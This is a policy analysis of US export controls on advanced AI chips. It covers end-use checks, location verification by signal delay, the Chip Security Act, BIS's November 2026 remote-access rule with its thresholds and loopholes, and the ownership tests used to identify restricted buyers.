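In an end-use check, officials visit or make inquiries to confirm that an exported item is where it should be and that the owner is using it as declared. BIS can do this before it grants a licence, to see whether the buyer is real, or after delivery, to see whether the goods arrived and are still there. For AI servers, the officer would ideally compare the serial numbers on the racks with the seller's records and ask who rents the machines.

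BIS has few people for this work. In the early 2020s it had about a dozen export control officers stationed abroad, and together with other officials they completed roughly 1,000 to 1,500 checks a year. These covered all kinds of controlled products, including machine tools and aircraft parts, so only a fraction can have involved AI chips. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, the agency's resources are so constrained that a crackdown on smuggling is almost impossible.

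American officers have no legal powers on foreign soil, so every on-site check depends on the host government. Singapore helped with the check at Megaspeed, a company under investigation over suspected smuggling, according to Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’*. China allows checks under a 2004 understanding with the United States. Its Ministry of Commerce arranges them and its officials come along, so the buyer knows about them in advance and Beijing can delay them.

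Since October 2022, BIS has been able to put a company on its Unverified List if a government prevents a check for 60 days. Listing takes away licence exceptions and adds paperwork. After another 60 days, BIS can move the company to the Entity List. These measures penalise the buyer even when its government caused the delay, and they restrict only future purchases.

IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* considers cheaper ways to inspect a data centre than visiting it. An auditor can remotely direct an employee with a camera around the building, which saves a flight but is easier to stage than a visit, especially now that software can produce convincing fake video. Sellers can also carry out inspections. Nvidia says it checks customers' sites after delivery to make sure its products are still where they are allowed to be, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens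 AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*. Nvidia knows its hardware better than officials do, but it also wants to keep selling to the customers it inspects.

### How many visits would be enough

Inspectors can learn a lot from a modest number of visits if they choose the sites at random. Suppose that 5% of the sites with controlled chips have diverted some of them, and that inspectors always detect the diversion when they visit one of these sites. Each random visit then has a 95% chance of finding nothing. If there are many sites, the chance that 60 random visits all find nothing is about 0.95^60, or 4.6%, so 60 visits have about a 95% chance of finding at least one case.

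Rarer diversion takes more visits to detect. If only 1% of sites were involved, 60 visits would have a 45% chance of finding a case, and it would take about 300 to get back to 95%. Inspectors also miss some diversion. If they noticed it at only half of the sites they visited where it was happening, 60 visits at the original 5% rate would find a case about 78% of the time.

Even so, a dozen officers could manage 60 visits. But officials don't choose sites at random. They go where they have a tip, a suspicious invoice or a large licence to protect, which is a sensible way to use scarce officers but tells them little about the sites they never visit. If half of these checks turned up a problem, that wouldn't mean half of all buyers were cheating. Owners and host governments can also refuse visits, and the sites where they do are likely to differ from the rest.

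A random sample also needs a complete list to draw from. BIS can list the addresses on its licences and in the records it has gathered, but not the addresses of chips that a buyer has resold. An inspector at the declared site could notice that those chips were missing only if he knew how many to expect. It is also hard to estimate the number of smuggled chips from the number of sites where inspectors find violations. Erich Grunewald of IAPS told Transformer that a smuggled shipment may contain anywhere from a handful of chips to 10,000, so one large site that the sample missed could hold more smuggled chips than all the small sites it caught.

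### Timing a reply

Another method is to ask the chip itself. Location verification by signal delay relies on the fact that no signal can travel faster than light. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends a message to the chip. The chip signs its answer with a secret key stored inside it, and the landmark measures how long the exchange took. The chip can't be further away than a signal could have travelled in half that time:

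maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels about 200 km through optical fibre in a millisecond (ms), or a thousandth of a second. If a chip's reply arrives 10 ms after an inspector sends a signal, the round trip was at most about 2,000 km, so the chip is at most about 1,000 km away. It is probably much closer, since cables rarely run straight and the chip needs some time to answer. A cautious inspector might use the speed of light in a vacuum instead, in case part of the route was a radio link, which would raise the limit to 1,500 km.

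If an owner says a server is in Malaysia, a landmark computer in Singapore can test the claim by timing the server's replies. The island of Hainan, in the far south of China, is more than 1,900 km from Singapore, so a reply within 10 ms rules out China even if the signal travels at the speed of light in a vacuum. A reply after 40 ms puts the server within 4,000 km by fibre, an area that includes Malaysia but also much of southern and eastern China. The server might have been moved, or it might be on a slow network. Because a reply can be delayed but cannot arrive sooner than physics allows, the method is better at confirming that a chip is where its owner says than at proving that it is somewhere else.

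The landmark also has to be close enough to the chip that the circle of possible locations around the landmark doesn't cross the border. Hanoi is less than 200 km from China, so even a chip that replied to a landmark there within 2 ms could be on either side of the border. More landmarks help, because the chip must be inside the circle around each of them.

GPS would be more precise than delay measurements, but AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains that its signals are vulnerable to forgery and often can't get through the walls of a data centre. IAPS considers delay measurements much harder to falsify and precise enough for export controls. The scheme also involves verifying a chip's identity, and modern chips already have the technology to do this. According to Transformer, developers have used it in commercial products and demonstrated it for AI security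 on Nvidia's H100.

A good reply shows that a device with the right key was within a certain distance at a certain moment. It doesn't show who is using the chip or what happens between tests. A machine in Johor could pass every test while training a model for a company in Beijing. Chips in boxes can't reply, and IAPS notes that the method provides little information during shipping and storage. The 600,000 H200s reported in Hong Kong warehouses would not have replied. IAPS suggests using timed replies as a first check, then sending an inspector or asking for video when something looks wrong.

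The technical weak point is the cryptographic key that a chip uses to sign its answers. Wayne Tee and Jonathan Happel warn that someone with physical access to a chip could potentially extract the key, after which a correct signature would no longer prove that the chip itself had answered. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, they propose identifying each chip by small physical differences instead. Their prototype recognised chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small-scale tests, and a tracking system would have to tell hundreds of thousands apart.

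### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's software

Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and members of both parties backed a companion bill in the House. The act would direct the Commerce Department to require that controlled chips have a way for their location to be verified before they are exported. Exporters would have to tell BIS if they learned that someone had diverted a chip or tampered with it. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House also called on the government to explore location checks.

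Under the bill, companies could track chips through site inspections, sworn statements or a signal from the chip, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review. A sworn statement would add little to the certificates that exporters already sign. The signal is the hardest of the three to evade, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, concluded in September 2026 that it was also the cheapest.

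The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in March 2026. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported that by early December, leaders of both chambers and the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee had agreed to attach it, with minimal changes, to the annual defence bill. Both chambers still had to vote at that point, but the measure is likely to become law because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for about half a century. Commerce would then have to write the detailed rules, which will determine whether a chipmaker can satisfy the law with paperwork.

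The chip industry changed its position as the bill advanced. In 2025 Nvidia said publicly that it could not track its products after a sale. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called the bill's requirements untested and possibly unworkable. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that of course they could do it. He concedes that they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not comment, so this is one interested party's account. But Reuters reported in 2025 that Google already tracked the AI chips in its own data centres, which makes it hard to accept that tracking is impossible.

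Nvidia had also built something similar. In December 2025 it showed a software service that estimates a chip's location from the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. Customers could choose whether to install it. The product, Fleet Intelligence, became generally available in May 2026. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would make the software compulsory outside the United States for "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. Jensen Huang, who had returned as chief executive after 11 days out of the job, was due to face House committees the next day.

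TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) describes how Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software works. An open-source program on each server has read-only access to data about the chips and sends it to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. Customers can then show BIS auditors which chips they have and where they are. The program runs on Nvidia's last three chip generations, but it cryptographically checks that the hardware is genuine only on the newer two, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The H200, the model BIS licenses for China, belongs to the oldest generation, Hopper, and so lacks this check.

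Nvidia says that Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips. BIS approved almost nine times as many for Chinese buyers alone. Those buyers include big internet companies such as Tencent, which are not usually counted as neoclouds, so it isn't clear that the new requirement would reach them. Nvidia has given no starting date, and it has not disclosed how it will enforce the requirement or what will happen to customers who refuse, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Nvidia and its customers hold the data, so BIS would see them in an audit and not in real time.

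Opponents of compulsory tracking often cite the Clipper Chip, an American proposal of the 1990s for an encryption device with a built-in way for the government to read messages. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a campaign group that supports the Chip Security Act, replies that the bill explicitly forbids such backdoors and does not require a switch to turn chips off. This reply addresses concerns about the bill itself better than concerns about what might follow it. Foster plans to propose next year that advanced chips be required to verify a licence to operate before going online. Under the present bill, officials who located a diverted chip could do nothing to it remotely.

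Privacy matters most for small buyers. The 2025 Senate text covered whole export classifications, which include Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for video games. A writer for PC Gamer found the idea of tracking a gamer's card as a potential threat to national security "a little silly". A cloud company has less to fear from revealing its location, which it has probably advertised already. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes a less intrusive design in which machines check that nearby machines are still there. This would show when one server had left the group without disclosing the group's location, but it would not detect the whole group moving together.

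China objects to location features over control, and its cybersecurity regulator has questioned Nvidia about whether they could give Americans a way into Chinese systems. Nvidia firmly denies that they could. Beijing's objection is weak in Malaysia or Thailand, where buyers supposedly have nothing to hide from Washington and tracking would be most useful.

Cost estimates differ because they cover different things. IAPS expects a software-only system to cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. That is about the price of three of the eight-chip servers that smugglers were selling in 2025, and a tiny fraction of Nvidia's revenue. The estimate excludes the staff who would follow up every late reply and any new circuits in future chips, which would use power and reduce performance as well as cost money. Even if those raised the total a hundredfold, the cost per chip would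 be small.

### How many chips go missing

Nobody has a count of diverted chips, but estimates have risen. A year after the first controls, CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, forecast that Chinese buyers could smuggle thousands to tens of thousands of AI chips a year if they tried. The figure most often used now is 140,000 chips in 2024, worth $5 billion to $7 billion, which the Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes in support of the Chip Security Act. It matches the middle estimate in a 2025 CNAS study, whose range ran from about 10,000 chips to several hundred thousand. With a range that wide, the middle figure is a rough guide at best, and campaigners who quote it alone make the evidence look firmer than it is.

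The value is plausible. It works out at $36,000 to $50,000 per chip, about what an H200 and its share of the server cost on the grey market in 2025. The Financial Times, as Transformer relates, found that $1 billion of Nvidia chips had reached China in three months of 2025, a rate of $4 billion a year. But most researchers rely on the same few kinds of evidence, such as court papers, sellers' advertisements and interviews with traders, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks. They may all miss the same hidden trade, or count one server twice when several dealers advertise it.

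Nvidia disputes that the problem is large. In 2025 Huang said there was no evidence of any diversion. By October 2026 the company was saying that the authorities and the press had found only an insignificant amount compared with the computing power China already had. That claim covers only the diversion that has been detected, so it could be true even if the real total is large. It is also getting harder to defend. El Español cites a Reuters report that a former Megaspeed executive helped to arrange at least $7.5 billion of shipments to Chinese companies, which is more than the usual estimate of diversion for the whole of 2024. Investigators have not yet proved this.

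The best-documented cases come from prosecutions. In a joint statement in November 2026, the Justice and Commerce Departments said that prosecutors had charged 17 defendants in six investigations since the Trump administration took office, over the alleged smuggling of semiconductors worth billions of dollars. Some of the defendants may be acquitted. The number of cases also depends on how actively the government investigates. If Commerce's investigations stalled in 2025, as insiders alleged to CBS News, there would be few cases even if many chips had gone to China.

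In March 2026, after a smuggling case involving servers from the American company Super Micro, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Jim Banks asked Commerce to consider pausing every active licence for advanced Nvidia chips bound for China or for intermediaries in Southeast Asia, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Senators call for a halt to Nvidia GPU exports*. Nvidia denied any knowledge of the scheme. A pause would have cut off licensed buyers in China that had never handled the servers.

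## Knowing who rents computing power

A developer that cannot buy advanced chips may be able to rent them in another country. It signs a contract for a few hundred servers, uploads its data and code over an encrypted connection, and downloads the finished model. The chips stay where the exporter said they would be, so a location check would not reveal the rental.

A Chinese company could rent computing power from a big American cloud provider or from a local firm that had built a data centre for such customers. It could also pay a company outside China to train a model for it. In ChinaTalk's January 2025 podcast *EMERGENCY EDITION*, the industry analyst Dylan Patel said that ByteDance was a top customer at Oracle, Google and several other clouds. He also said that Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, roughly as much as Meta had worldwide at the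 start of 2024. He cited no documents, but the trade pattern supports his account. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of AI chips as demand in China collapsed. Smugglers probably took some of those chips, but companies that could rent computing power legally had less reason to smuggle.

### How US law treated renting before November 2026

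BIS used to advise that renting out computing power fell outside export controls, because "the service provider is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology". WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes this guidance, which cloud companies relied on for years.

In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule that came closer to addressing the problem. From 17 November that year, suppliers needed a licence to ship advanced chips to almost any country if the chips were "for an entity" that was headquartered, or whose ultimate parent was headquartered, in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country such as China. BIS gave the example of a Chinese-headquartered cloud provider that runs the machines in another country. The rule did not expressly mention companies from other countries, such as Malaysia, that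 run the machines and rent them to Chinese companies, and many companies concluded that such rentals were legal.

In January 2024 BIS proposed a know-your-customer rule for cloud companies. American providers, and the foreign firms that resell their services, would have had to verify the identity of their foreign customers. They would also have had to tell the Commerce Department when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. BIS appears never to have issued a final version. Even if it had taken effect, the rule would not have covered a Malaysian firm that bought its own servers and rented them out, because such a firm is neither an American provider nor a reseller of an American provider's services.

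A year later, five days before the Biden administration left office, BIS published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the Diffusion Rule. It would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with easier terms for 18 favoured countries and limits on how many chips many others could receive. Data-centre operators could have applied for a special status if they accepted security conditions. The rule also controlled the weights of the most capable closed models, which would have made it harder for a Chinese company to train such a model abroad and take it home.

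Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule. Shortly before that date, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told his enforcement staff to ignore it, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. The text stayed in the regulations until BIS formally removed most of it in November 2026. In the meantime, BIS warned that supplying chips to a cloud provider that would use them to train models for Chinese companies was a red flag for military-intelligence use or weapons of mass destruction. BIS could add a foreign company to the Entity List for training a model with such uses for a Chinese customer.

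The unenforced rule also left companies unsure whether the 2023 requirement still applied. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that guidance of 31 May 2026 settled this by confirming that a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary still needed a licence wherever it was. In the same guidance, BIS (2026) said that, "until further notice", bona fide data-centre operators did not have to stop using chips they already had.

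Congress has considered giving BIS explicit power over cloud access. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by an overwhelming majority in mid-January 2026 (Li 2026, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*). BIS had lobbied for the bill, but the bill had not become law when BIS issued its own rule in November. It will lapse unless it passes before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

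### The rule in force since 19 November 2026

BIS (2026) announced the new rule on 15 November, and it took effect on publication four days later. The press release said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. WilmerHale takes this unusual statement as a sign that agencies had disagreed over whether to issue the rule, which BIS now has to enforce.

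The rule adds section 744.24 to the export regulations. It does not define remote access, and its main licence requirement applies to the hardware. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips, or servers that contain them, to a foreign data centre if the supplier knows that the data centre provides or will provide more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP of computing power to restricted companies. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or a Group D:5 country.

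Because the requirement depends on an export, a re-export or a transfer inside a foreign country, it does not appear to cover a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia. The 2024 proposal would have covered that case.

A server maker with an order from a data centre in Japan, for example, must obtain information from the data centre about how it checks its customers. The information must show whether restricted persons directly or indirectly own or control any customer, so the data centre has to ask its customers who owns and controls them. The server maker keeps this information and must be able to produce it if BIS asks, but BIS does not receive it automatically and may never see it.

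If no licence is needed, the server maker can ship, but it must still tell the data centre that renting the machines to restricted companies above the threshold would later require permission from BIS. Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) describes this duty.

Law firms disagree about what happens if the data centre cannot or will not answer. Holland & Knight, WilmerHale and Katten all say that BIS will presume the supplier knows of a prohibited use. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes a refusal as a red flag that the supplier must resolve before going ahead, and Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) calls it a warning sign. These readings are consistent if the presumption applies to a supplier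 that leaves the red flag unresolved. Under the export regulations, "knowledge" of a prohibited use already includes awareness that it is highly probable, and officials can infer that awareness when someone deliberately avoids the facts.

The difference matters most to a supplier with other evidence, such as public ownership records or an audit. Under the red-flag reading, the supplier could use that evidence to resolve the doubt and ship. Under a strict presumption, it would have less scope to do so. Neither reading lets a supplier treat silence as a satisfactory answer, and a cautious supplier would apply for a licence.

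The rule also covers work that someone else does for a restricted company. A Singaporean firm might rent 1,000 H200s in Japan and use them to train a model for a Chinese carmaker. The server maker would need a licence if it had reason to know about the arrangement, even though nobody in China logs in to the machines. According to Holland & Knight, BIS's explanation of the rule extends this to customers "providing SI models to a D:5 company" (BIS now writes "SI", for super intelligence, where it used to write AI). Read literally, this could include a European developer that trains a model for its own business and then sells access to a Chinese bank, though few server makers know that much about their customers' customers.

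BIS treats switching already installed chips to a restricted use as a transfer within the country, which needs a licence even if the chips never move. Whoever has the chips must get the licence, including an operator that had no part in importing them. WilmerHale notes that the rule makes no exception for data centres run by American companies.

Operators that were already serving restricted companies above the threshold have 90 days from the effective date, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Those that miss the deadline "face future export restrictions", according to the rule as quoted by Morrison Foerster. That threat is serious for a data centre that expects to buy new chips every year or two, but much weaker for an operator that plans to run its existing servers until they wear out. WilmerHale points out that the rule does not identify which legal prohibition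 these licences would lift.

BIS reviews applications under section 744.24 case by case. A Chinese company may therefore find it easier to get permission to rent a thousand advanced chips in Japan than to buy them there, since purchases generally face a presumption of denial.

The rule exempts data centres that provide computing power only for "commercial recommender systems", which online shops and social media companies use to rank products or posts. The exemption does not cover systems that generate new content, and the supplier has to report the arrangement to BIS. Compliance is hard to monitor because the same chip can switch between ranking videos and training a chatbot within a day, and the operator may see only how busy the machine is.

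### Working out the threshold

About 760 H200s at 15,800 TPP each, or 95 servers, would reach the threshold. TechCrunch reached a similar figure of about 750 H100s or H200s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips have more than twice the TPP, so fewer than half as many would reach the limit. A data centre that replaces its servers with newer ones could therefore cross the threshold without adding customers or machines.

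The Chinese developer DeepSeek said it used about 2.8 million chip-hours to train its V3 model on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips. A cluster of 760 similar chips would take about five months to do this. A customer renting just under the threshold could therefore train a serious model slowly, but would have far less computing power than the largest developers use.

The limit applies to capacity, regardless of how long a customer uses it. On a plain reading, a customer could use 700 H200s continuously for a year without triggering it, but access to 800 for one afternoon would trigger it.

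It is less clear whether the operator has to add up the computing power that its customers rent. If ten unrelated Chinese companies each rented 100 H200s, the total would be 15.8 million TPP. WilmerHale describes counting the access that restricted companies receive at a data centre, which suggests that the total matters, but Katten refers to computing power supplied to a single restricted company. An operator with many small Chinese customers would want BIS to settle this, and can submit comments until 19 January 2027.

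A rental below 12,000,000 TPP can still be restricted under the older "for an entity" control. BIS says this control applies, for example, when a restricted company buys the chips, or when it is the exclusive or primary remote user of a data centre, with more than 50% of its computing power. The TPP test and the "for an entity" test can both apply to the same site. The table shows how they apply to invented data centres, each with one Chinese customer and only H200 chips.

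| Chips in the data centre | Chips the Chinese company rents | Share of capacity | Aggregate TPP | More than 50%? | Above 12,000,000 TPP? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 300 | 75% | 4.7 million | Yes | No |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 10% | 15.8 million | No | Yes |
| 2,000 | 1,500 | 75% | 23.7 million | Yes | Yes |
| 10,000 | 500 | 5% | 7.9 million | No | No |

Only the last arrangement avoids both tests, and BIS could still argue that the older control covers it, because the 50% share is just an example. On BIS's reading, the supplier to the 400-chip centre would need a licence under the older control, even though the rental is well below the new threshold.

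### Licences for five countries

The same document sets the licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The requirement applies whatever the buyer plans to do with the chips and also covers transfers within each country. The Commerce Secretary can add countries. A separate version for the United Arab Emirates exempts deals in which every party has prior approval.

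For a local data-centre company in Johor, the country licence may matter more than section 744.24, because officials can ask about its tenants before any chips arrive and can refuse the licence. That puts them in a much stronger position than trying to recover chips later. Section 744.24 adds most where no country licence applies, as with a data centre in Japan, or where the machines arrived before November 2026.

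Buyers with an American headquarters or parent are exempt in the five countries, but their suppliers must send BIS monthly reports with detailed product information. (Katten writes that the American recipients must report, but WilmerHale and Morrison Foerster say the suppliers must.) The reports will give BIS a regular count of the chips that American cloud companies install in Malaysia or Singapore, which it lacked when servers went there directly from Taiwan.

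The reports cover hardware, so BIS would still have to ask the cloud company who rents it. If Patel was right about ByteDance's suppliers, American clouds were among the main ones Chinese companies rented from, so this exemption depends heavily on section 744.24 working.

### How a renter could stay hidden

The easiest way round the threshold is to rent from several providers. If a Chinese company rented 700 H200s from each of five unrelated providers, it would have 3,500 chips and about 55 million TPP, but each provider would be supplying only 11 million.

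BIS anticipated part of this problem by adding together "linked data centers", meaning sites that share resources and workloads as one pool, whether over private cables or other networks. An operator therefore cannot avoid the rule by dividing one cluster between two buildings. The rule also covers the cases that matter most for training, since chips working on one large model have to exchange results constantly. But a company can run finished models or many small experiments on machines that are not connected. If the customer joined the five sites with its own software, they might count as linked, but the providers might not know. Nobody is responsible for adding up what one customer rents from competing clouds, and the providers have commercial reasons to keep their customer lists from each other.

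Resellers make it harder to know who is using the chips. A data centre may rent 2,000 chips to a firm in Singapore that divides them among its own clients. The rule covers indirect access through such a firm, but a supplier breaks it only if the supplier knows, or should have realised, that this was happening. Each company in the chain has to pass on accurate information about the next, but a reseller that does so could lose its best customers.

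Companies can also lie about who owns them. A signed statement that a customer has no Chinese owner gives the supplier a good record to show BIS, even if the statement is false. If it proves false, BIS can use it against whoever signed it, provided it can reach them. Local law can also help. WorldECR (2025) reported that Singapore charged three men with fraud after an American investigation into whether DeepSeek had got round the controls on Nvidia chips.

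The answers to a supplier's questions can also go out of date. A data centre that truthfully reports no Chinese customers in March can sign one in April, and BIS then depends on the operator to recognise the change and apply for a licence. If the operator says nothing, officials may not notice until it orders more servers. Cloud providers do at least keep billing records, so an investigator who gets access can reconstruct who rented what, and when.

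### What host governments record

American officials cannot simply demand those billing records from a foreign company, and a foreign government may not have them. In November 2026 Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres there would have to disclose their power use and their imports of graphics processors (the kind of chip Nvidia makes), according to The Vanguard USA. Since July 2025 Malaysia has also required a permit and 30 days' notice to export or tranship advanced American AI chips.

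Import figures would let officials compare what arrived in Malaysia with what suppliers said they had sent. Power use can help check whether the chips are running. If an operator declares 5,000 chips but its building uses only enough electricity for 500, the operator should have to explain the difference. Power use is too coarse a measure to detect a rental near the threshold, because 95 H200 servers draw about one megawatt before cooling, while Patel estimated Malaysia's recent growth at three gigawatts. Officials couldn't tell from either measure who is renting the chips.

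Singapore warned companies in April 2025 not to use the city-state to evade other countries' controls on chips and AI technology. WorldECR called the advisory unprecedented, but it is weaker than a duty to report customers.

The Commerce Department says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and could respond with import restrictions or Entity List designations. That gives governments a reason to cooperate, but those with large data-centre industries also have a reason not to check tenants closely. Good records also make violations on a government's own territory easier to find, which could discourage it from collecting them if Washington punishes the violations they reveal.

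### Objections to the rule

BIS claims that the older control always covered some rentals. According to Holland & Knight, BIS says in its explanation of the new rule that the 2023 wording "is not, and has never been" limited to cases where the restricted company receives the chips. BIS therefore says that companies that broke the requirement should report themselves. National Law Review treats this as a retroactive ban, and Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about earlier deals "contestable".

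The history supports the critics. BIS had told cloud companies that computing services were outside its rules, and it supported a bill to extend its powers to those services. Its 2023 example also involved a Chinese company running its own machines. BIS can reply that the words "for an entity" are broad, and that it warned suppliers in May 2025 about providers that train models for Chinese companies. But a company that followed the old guidance has good reason to feel misled. It also cannot tell how much the backdated claim covers, because BIS names purchases and majority use of a data centre only as examples.

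The claim may also affect how much BIS learns. Companies that fear penalties could volunteer records of past rentals, which would help investigators trace the trade. Or they could decide, on their lawyers' advice, that they broke no rule and have nothing to report.

There is also a dispute over whether BIS has the power to regulate rentals at all. WilmerHale doubts that Congress has authorised every part of the rule, and that doubt is harder to dismiss because Congress has not finished passing the Remote Access Security Act. BIS ties the licence to hardware, so its legal argument is stronger when a supplier ships new chips than when BIS treats a new rental contract for old chips as a transfer. If a court agreed with WilmerHale, BIS might still be able to question suppliers but lose control over machines already installed.

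Companies also object to the cost. The rule runs to 132 pages, and a data centre with no Chinese customers still has to show its suppliers that it has none. WilmerHale calls the threshold "notably low" and says that the Diffusion Rule's exception for low-volume orders would have let companies export more than twice as much computing power without a licence. More companies will probably need a licence than under that exception. But the Diffusion Rule would also have imposed licensing worldwide, while the new rule requires no licence for most sales to allied countries if the answers about customers are satisfactory. Cloud companies already have to know whom to bill, but they often don't know who owns the customer, and finding out is the expensive part.

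The rule does reduce chip sales, since data centres in South-East Asia bought American chips partly to serve Chinese tenants. Its supporters would answer that it was meant to stop these sales. While advanced chips remain scarce, other buyers can take many of the same servers, so the cost to Nvidia may be modest. That cost would grow if supply caught up with demand, or if Chinese companies moved their work to data centres that use Huawei's chips. Such a move would also leave American officials with no billing records to request for that work.

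Beijing could also make compliance risky. When BIS warned companies in May 2025 about using Huawei's Ascend chips, China's commerce ministry said that anyone who helped to carry out the American measures might be breaking China's law against foreign sanctions. If it made a similar threat over remote access, a data-centre operator that refused a Chinese customer, or passed details of the customer's ownership to an American supplier, could face legal action in China. An operator that did neither could lose its supply of American chips. Operators with no staff or assets in China could ignore the threat more easily than the large cloud companies that do business there. BIS could reduce the risk by granting licences quickly for ordinary commercial rentals, but it would then need to check compliance with the conditions of those licences too.

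## Finding out who owns the buyer

American and European rules use four tests, based on the company's name, its shareholders, whoever controls it, and the country where its ultimate parent has its headquarters. A buyer can pass one test and fail another, so a seller that knows who owns the buyer also needs to know which test applies to the sale.

### The four tests

A list of names is the simplest test to apply and the easiest to evade. Until 2025 the Entity List covered a listed company and its branches in the same country, but not a legally distinct subsidiary unless the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) listed that too. In the Affiliates Rule, *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025), BIS said that listed companies could set up new firms to get round their listing, and that it had frequently had to publish further rules to add them. The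 earlier "legally distinct" standard applies again while the Affiliates Rule is suspended, now until 10 January 2027. In the meantime, according to JD Supra's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10*, BIS wants exporters to check for signs that an unlisted subsidiary will pass goods to its listed parent.

OFAC treats a company as blocked if blocked persons own 50% or more of it, directly or indirectly, even if the company is not on a list. OFAC's *Revised Guidance on Entities Owned by Persons* (2014) extended this to companies in which several blocked persons together own 50% or more. The Affiliates Rule uses the same threshold for the Entity List, for BIS's separate list of military end users, and for some of the persons OFAC has blocked. BIS reasoned that exporters already check ownership for OFAC, so a matching test would burden them less than one with a lower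 threshold. But it invited comments on whether 50% was too high.

The European Union's asset freezes under the Russia and Belarus sanctions extend to companies that a listed person controls, as well as companies they own. In July 2024 the EU changed the ownership threshold from more than 50% to "50% or more", according to Akin Gump's *EU Publishes New Best Practices Guidance, including Updated Ownership Test* (2024). Control includes the power to appoint or remove most of a company's board. Freshfields, a law firm, reports that in recent cases about trusts the Court of Justice extended control to every form of power or influence over assets, even where no legal link exists.

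A broad test leaves more room for dispute. Global Sanctions' *EU Court of Justice judgment on ownership and control* (2026) describes how several Lithuanian banks froze the accounts of a local company, EM System, because a sanctioned Belarusian held half its shares. The company challenged the freeze. According to Malta's Sanctions Monitoring Board, the court held that a 50% stake creates a presumption of control, but that the company and the shareholder must both be able to rebut it.

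The BIS headquarters test for advanced chips ignores the lists altogether and depends only on where the buyer or its ultimate parent is based.

| | OFAC's 50% rule | BIS Affiliates Rule | EU asset freezes | BIS headquarters test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whose ownership counts | Blocked persons | Parties on the Entity List or military end-user list, and some blocked persons | Listed persons | Any ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country |
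| Threshold | 50% or more | 50% or more | 50% or more, or control | No percentage stated |
| Stakes of several owners | Added together | Added together | Added together | Not relevant |
| Control without 50% | Does not count | Red flag only | Counts | Unclear |
| Effect | Freezes property | Requires a licence for goods under US export rules | Freezes funds | Requires a licence for advanced chips |
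| Status in December 2026 | In force | Suspended | In force | In force |

The headquarters test is easy to apply to a wholly owned subsidiary of Alibaba, but harder to apply to a joint venture split equally between a Chinese and a Malaysian company, or to a start-up whose founders have moved its head office from Shanghai to Singapore. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) gives no method for deciding which company is the ultimate parent.

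The test can also make it harder for a Chinese company to get H200s for use abroad than at home. *总部在哪里，管制跟到哪里*, a Chinese-language legal analysis on Mondaq, points out that the January 2026 rule eased reviews for buyers in China but not for their subsidiaries abroad. A Chinese company can therefore get case-by-case review for chips it installs in Shenzhen, while its Malaysian subsidiary faces a presumption of denial for the same model.

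Sellers may not have applied the headquarters test consistently. After BIS restated it in May 2026, Chris McGuire, the former White House official, said Chinese companies had very likely been buying Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips "at scale" through foreign subsidiaries (NewsX, 2026, *Why US Suddenly Blocked Nvidia AI Chips From Reaching Chinese Firms Worldwide*). One unnamed industry source said hundreds of thousands of chips could have been bought this way, which is thin evidence for so large a figure. Lawyers quoted in the South China Morning Post regarded the guidance as a clarification, not a new restriction (Liu, 2026, *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?*). If they are right, any such purchases already needed licences.

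### Three shareholdings worked through

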